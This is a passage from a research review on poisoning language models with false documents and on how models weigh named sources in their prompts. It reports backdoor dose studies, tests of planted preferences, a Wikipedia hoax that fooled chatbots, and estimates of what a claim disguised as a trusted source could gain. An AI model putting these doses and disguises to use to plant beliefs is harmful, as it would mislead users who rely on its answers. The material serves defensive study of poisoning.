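The true and false texts were written in the same five styles, from social media posts to encyclopedia entries and academic prose. Neither set therefore looked more reliable, and the false answers gained influence through repetition alone.

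### Trigger phrases and false beliefs

The best-known result on small numbers of false documents concerns *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger preceded random gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

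This result does not show that 250 web pages can make a model believe a falsehood. A false claim about Mount Vesuvius competes with everything else the model has read about the volcano, while an unusual trigger phrase has hardly any clean text to compete with. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues created a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

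The result is probably more relevant to uncontested claims. Like a backdoor trigger, the invented word "zud" appears only in the planted documents. If the number of documents needed depends on how much text competes with them, and not on the total size of the data, then a false definition of "zud" might need no more documents in a huge training set than in a small one. But this is an inference from backdoors, since Souly and colleagues did not test beliefs.

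An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), tested both backdoors and beliefs. It used models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of the attacks used a trigger, while the fourth aimed to change the models' answers for every user without one. This fourth attack covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were all false, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

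The models still leaned towards the planted answers after *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. However, the dose was large. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if divided equally. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims usually begin to take hold in fine-tuning at a similar dose, between 1 and 5 million tokens. The 2024 study tested smaller doses only with the gibberish backdoor, which survived instruction tuning at 0.001% of the data, but that figure does not apply to false beliefs.

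### Planted preferences before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues later tested smaller amounts of planted text, without a trigger. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text mixed with a small amount of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often, in new comparisons, a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. "Boeing is better" is a preference rather than a plain falsehood, although the planted texts also gave factual-sounding reasons.

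The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added for the smallest and largest models, compared with clean models of the same size. The token counts are approximate, calculated from training sets of about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training text | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
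| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the amount of planted text predicted its effect much better than its share of the data did. A share of 0.001% added 3.0 points in the small model and 11.2 in the large one, which had received 20 times as many planted tokens. Similar amounts had similar effects in both models, and the three sizes in between followed roughly the same curve. This resembles the finding that backdoors need a nearly constant number of documents, although no trigger was involved here. The amount may matter more than the share because web pages rarely compare these companies directly, so even a large training set may contain little that contradicts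 the planted text.

Instruction tuning, which used no planted text, removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the increase, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The trend was not smooth, since the 709-million-parameter model kept less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The scores come from only 20 new comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points may be noise.

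It is unclear why the planted beliefs in the 2024 study persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both studies used a dose of 0.1% and compared the probabilities of opposing answers, but they used different data for instruction tuning. Training on assistant conversations may teach a model to avoid taking sides between companies, which would weaken a planted preference for Boeing without affecting a false belief about Mont Blanc. Nobody has tested this explanation. A developer cannot assume from the smaller study that instruction tuning will remove false facts from a large model.

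### The dose at which a source cue could matter

None of these studies compares the same number of false documents with and without a source cue, so none measures amplification. Graf and colleagues came closest by varying the format of the planted text while keeping the dose at 0.1%. Some texts had "User" and "Assistant" labels, some had "Q" and "A", and some had none. Before instruction tuning, the three formats had nearly the same effect, with increases of 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points in the largest model. But a chat label does not signal reliability, so this result cannot show what an imitator would gain from copying a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

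The dose studies do help show where to look for amplification. Suppose that a cue makes each planted document count as much as $k$ plain ones. If $B(n)$ is the belief rate after training on $n$ plain documents, then

$$\text{amplification} = B(kn) - B(n)$$

A cue that gives a document more weight can have a large effect only where additional documents would still raise the belief rate. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, the preference for the planted company was 63.7% at the lowest dose, 71.2% at the middle dose and 71.5% at the highest. A cue that multiplied a document's weight by ten would therefore add 7.5 points at the lowest dose but only 0.3 at the middle one.

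Fine-tuning gives similar results. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also reports an experiment that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false facts and tested it without any help from the prompt. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. If a cue made each of 100 documents as effective as five, it would raise the belief rate by about 4 percentage points. The same cue could add more with fewer documents, since most of the rise came before 100. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents with a larger model and different claims, so experimenters have to find an informative number of documents for each set-up.

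A cue that imitates a reliable source may matter most when the number of false documents falls just short of what plain text requires. In the backdoor experiments, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. If beliefs have a similar threshold, as the abrupt changes in *Layer of Truth* suggest, a cue that multiplied each document's weight by 2.5 could make 100 documents succeed. It would not help with 20 documents, because they would count for only 50. A campaign with thousands of documents might succeed without the cue.

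An experiment could measure $k$ directly by training models on different numbers of documents that make the same claim, with and without the cue, and comparing how many it takes to reach the same belief rate. If 100 documents with the cue work as well as 300 without it, $k$ is about 3.

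## Trust in named sources when a model reads text in its prompt

A planted claim can also reach a finished model through its prompt, for example in web search results. Experiments on this route show which sources a finished model prefers, and whether attributing the same claim to a different source changes its answer. They do not measure learning during training.

### Invented agencies, newspapers and users

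Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to choose between them. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They measured how much the names changed the probability of choosing table $A$:

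$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

If naming the sources raises the probability that a model chooses table A's version from 50% to 60%, the model's preference for A's source is 10 percentage points. This is similar to amplification, except that the cue acts in the prompt rather than during training.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies most, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", even when the source was a made-up username. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, naming a government agency gave a table a 29.6-point advantage over one without a source.

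All the names were invented, so the models must have been responding to the kind of source and not to any particular reputation. An imitator may therefore not need to use a real name. But the design made names unusually likely to matter, since nothing else in the tables could help a model choose between the two versions. When "Can't be answered" was added as an option, most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order.

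### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media that had more support. When two users supplied identical tables, every model switched to the users' version, with an average shift of 33.9 points. Every model also switched when one user's table appeared twice, with a shift of 30.0 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models kept to the agency's version.

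A careful reader would do the opposite and give more weight to a second witness than to one who repeats the same statement. With these models, a claim that appears in several search results could outweigh a better source even without any sign that it was reliable. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

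Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. Training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(R)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the answer probabilities of the original model and the copy. $U$ is a prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The $U$ term preserves the original model's source preferences, and the $R$ term penalizes the copy for responding to repetition.

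The researchers combined the fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility. The training prompts used newspapers and individuals, and the tests used agencies and social media users. When an agency's table conflicted with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the preference for the agency fell much less, from 29.6 points to 21.5. So repeating the unattributed table put it about 16 points ahead before the training, but afterwards the agency's table stayed about 12 points ahead despite the repetition.

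This result comes from one small model and from exact copies, which ordinary software could remove. Someone who plants the same claim on several pages can word it differently on each, and the researchers do not know whether the method would work in such realistic cases.

### Popularity and measured reliability

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used 132 real news sites to test whether models can tell reliable news sources from unreliable ones. This is a different ability from preferring newspapers to anonymous users. They chose the sites so that the reliable and unreliable groups had the same mix of popular and obscure sites. Their reliability scores combined several existing ratings.

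The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a particular country and year. They then told each model that a named site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. If a model changed its answer from 40 to 55, the size of its update was 15.

The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the size of the updates and each site's reliability and popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in rank. The correlation was 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Both relations were extremely weak, though the one with popularity was about twice as strong.

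These figures probably understate the effect of a source, because an update on a question about national income can be millions of times larger than one about class sizes. A second measure avoids this by comparing updates on the same question with the same error. The more reliable site produced the larger update in 51% to 52% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Ties count as half, so a model that accepts every claim, or rejects every claim, also scores 50%. Still, neither measure gives evidence that reliability mattered much.

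In Schuster and colleagues' experiment with invented sources, all 13 models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so later models may do better. The result does not seem to depend on the attribution coming from a user. When the researchers told two models that a web search had verified the attribution, or presented the claim as a retrieved snippet, the correlation with reliability did not change significantly.

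### Misjudging a site and ignoring one's own rating

A model could fail to favour reliable sites because it misjudges them or because it does not use its judgment when it answers. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that asked the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then to update more for reliable sites. They calculated three correlations:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
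|---|---|
| The model's rating and the site's measured reliability | 0.41 |
| The size of the update and the site's measured reliability | 0.089 |
| The size of the update and the model's own rating | 0.46 |

The models misjudged many sites, but their ratings were far better than guesses. They also applied those ratings inconsistently, even when told to use them. Correcting only one of these failures would not be enough. The models' updates would correlate with measured reliability at about 0.46 if their ratings were perfect but they used them no better, and at about 0.41 if they followed their present ratings perfectly.

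Even the correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much a model's trust in a site affects its update. The models saw the claim before they rated the site, so an absurd figure could have led to both a low rating and a small update. Part of the correlation would then come from the claim rather than from a settled view of the site.

### An untrustworthy page, alone and beside a better one

In the SMeL Test, models usually copied an untrustworthy document when it was the only one they had, but did much better when a reliable one contradicted it. Ahdritz and Kleiman also had models summarize a subject from one reliable and one unreliable document, and counted an error if the summary included a fact found only in the unreliable one. Each invented document carried the web address of its supposed source. The table gives the error rates for all three tasks when the unreliable document was attributed to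 4chan and the reliable one, if any, to Encyclopaedia Britannica.

| Model | 4chan document alone | Contradicted by Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. o3 almost always followed Britannica when its sources contradicted each other, but almost always repeated what 4chan said when they didn't. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries, Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that it often identified a document as unreliable early in its reasoning and then used it anyway. In one case it wrote that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed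 only in the story. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% for the invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that this may be because both articles were written in the style of news, which made them harder to tell apart. If so, imitating that style would help a planted claim, but the inserted facts were also of a different kind, which could explain some of the increase.

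Gemini's 24% error rate on the real articles came mostly from refusals to choose. When the researchers asked it to explain one refusal, it rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still gave no answer. A planted claim can therefore do some damage even if the model does not accept it, by stopping the model from giving the true answer.

A case from the open web resembles the single-document task. Stoner made up a world championship in the card game 6 Nimmt! and claimed to have won it. Stoner wrote the claim on a Wikipedia page and on a website that the page cited, so two sources seemed to agree. By Stoner's account, a few chatbots with web search then named Stoner as the champion.

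This single self-reported case cannot show how much the Wikipedia page contributed. Stoner gives no success rate and did not try the claim without Wikipedia. No championship existed, so there was probably no page to contradict the claim, and the results for lone documents suggest that the chatbots might also have repeated it from an obscure site. Stoner also predicts that models will absorb the false title in training, which nobody has tested. The case does show that an editing process may offer little protection on an obscure subject. The claim stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until the post drew attention to it, and then disappeared within minutes.

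### The outlet's name at the top of the page

Real outlets' names had a much larger effect in *Brand-as-Memory*, which tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The experimenters made screenshots of news articles, changed the newspaper's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" ranged from 99.8% for the New York Times to 1% for the National Enquirer (log-odds of 6.3 and −4.6). The ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, but with so few outlets the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.

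Layout may explain some of that range, because the four highly rated outlets appeared in a broadsheet design and the other four in a tabloid design. But the Daily Mail scored 1.5 and the Enquirer −4.6 in the same tabloid design, so the name also had a large effect.

The experimenters also compared carefully sourced articles with versions that gave the same facts in sensational language and relied on anonymous sources. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as strongly as the quality of the sourcing. The probability of a "Yes" answer was about 83% for the sensational version under a highly rated name and about 27% for the careful version under a poorly rated one. The name had a larger effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models. Instructing the Qwen model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet removed 89% of the name's effect.

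The question makes this result more likely because it asks about the source, not the article. A reader could sensibly call the New York Times trustworthy even after seeing one badly sourced story in it. The test also recorded only what the models said about a source, which often doesn't match how they treat that source when they have to choose between claims.

The outlet's web address alone outweighed the sourcing by about 1.5 to 1, while the author's name and an authority cited in the text had at most a tenth of the address's effect. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that citing famous institutions inside training documents did not make a false claim more believable. Both results suggest that mentioning NASA in an article has little influence compared with making the article seem to come from NASA, although nobody has tested the effect of an article's apparent source in training.

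### Advice from a dog

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models four-option exam questions and added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". They sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint, and measured how much the hint changed the log-odds of the suggested option, whether that option was right or wrong.

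A professor's suggestion had more influence than a friend's, but a dog's had nearly as much as a friend's. The dog's suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested option by an average of about 2.4 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.1 in Gemma 4 E2B. Shifts of that size would raise an option's probability from 25% to about 79% in Qwen and 73% in Gemma.

Guo and colleagues then told the models how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, an ideal reader should change the log-odds of its suggestion by

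$$\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

An ideal reader's shift towards the suggested answer is zero when the source is 25% accurate, which is no better than guessing, and negative below that. If a source is always wrong, its suggestion must be wrong, yet both Qwen and Gemma moved *towards* the suggestion even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% increased the shift by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, compared with 5.89 for the ideal reader.

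The models also moved slightly towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by an average of 0.44. When the researchers put a hint inside a mock search result with a warning not to trust it, the warning reduced the hint's influence but did not eliminate it. But the models moved away from an option when a professor said the answer was *not* that option. As with the denials in training documents, a negation inside the statement worked better than a comment about the statement.

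Guo and colleagues propose that training a model with rewards for agreeing with users could cause this. When they rewarded a small artificial network equally for following a useful source and a useless one, it learned to follow both. They could not check whether the language models they studied acquired the habit this way. Those models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better to statements about a source's reliability. The much larger model that Mayne and colleagues tested mostly followed warnings in its prompt.

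### What a borrowed name could gain

If models respond more to fame than to accuracy, imitating a famous source may work even when that source is unreliable. The Daily Mail's positive score fits this, since the professional ratings put its reliability low. But The Sun is also widely read and scored −0.7, so fame alone is apparently not enough. A preference for fame would also be harder to weaken, since falsehoods published under a newspaper's name do not make the newspaper less well known.

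How much an imitator gains by copying a source's name probably depends on what else is in the prompt. When a single site contradicted the model's own answer, the site's reliability made almost no difference, so source-weighting did little to protect the model, and an imitator would have gained little by copying a reliable site. The small models also responded only weakly to stated accuracy. Changing a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% would raise the probability of its suggestion from 50% to about 81% in Qwen and 60% in Gemma, compared with 99.7% for the ideal reader.

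An imitator could gain more when documents conflict. When Britannica contradicted a 4chan post, o3 was wrong only 1.3% of the time. If the post could pass for a second Britannica article, o3 might choose the false answer about half the time, an increase of almost 49 percentage points. For Llama 3.3 70B, which was already wrong 18.3% of the time, the increase would be about 32 points. The model that best resists an undisguised falsehood would therefore have the largest increase in errors under a perfect disguise. Nobody has run this comparison, and assuming a perfect disguise favors the imitator.

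Search software, like a training pipeline, can attach a page's real address to its text, which makes a reliable source harder to imitate. A screenshot has no such label unless the software adds one, so a model that reads the image may have only the masthead to identify the source.
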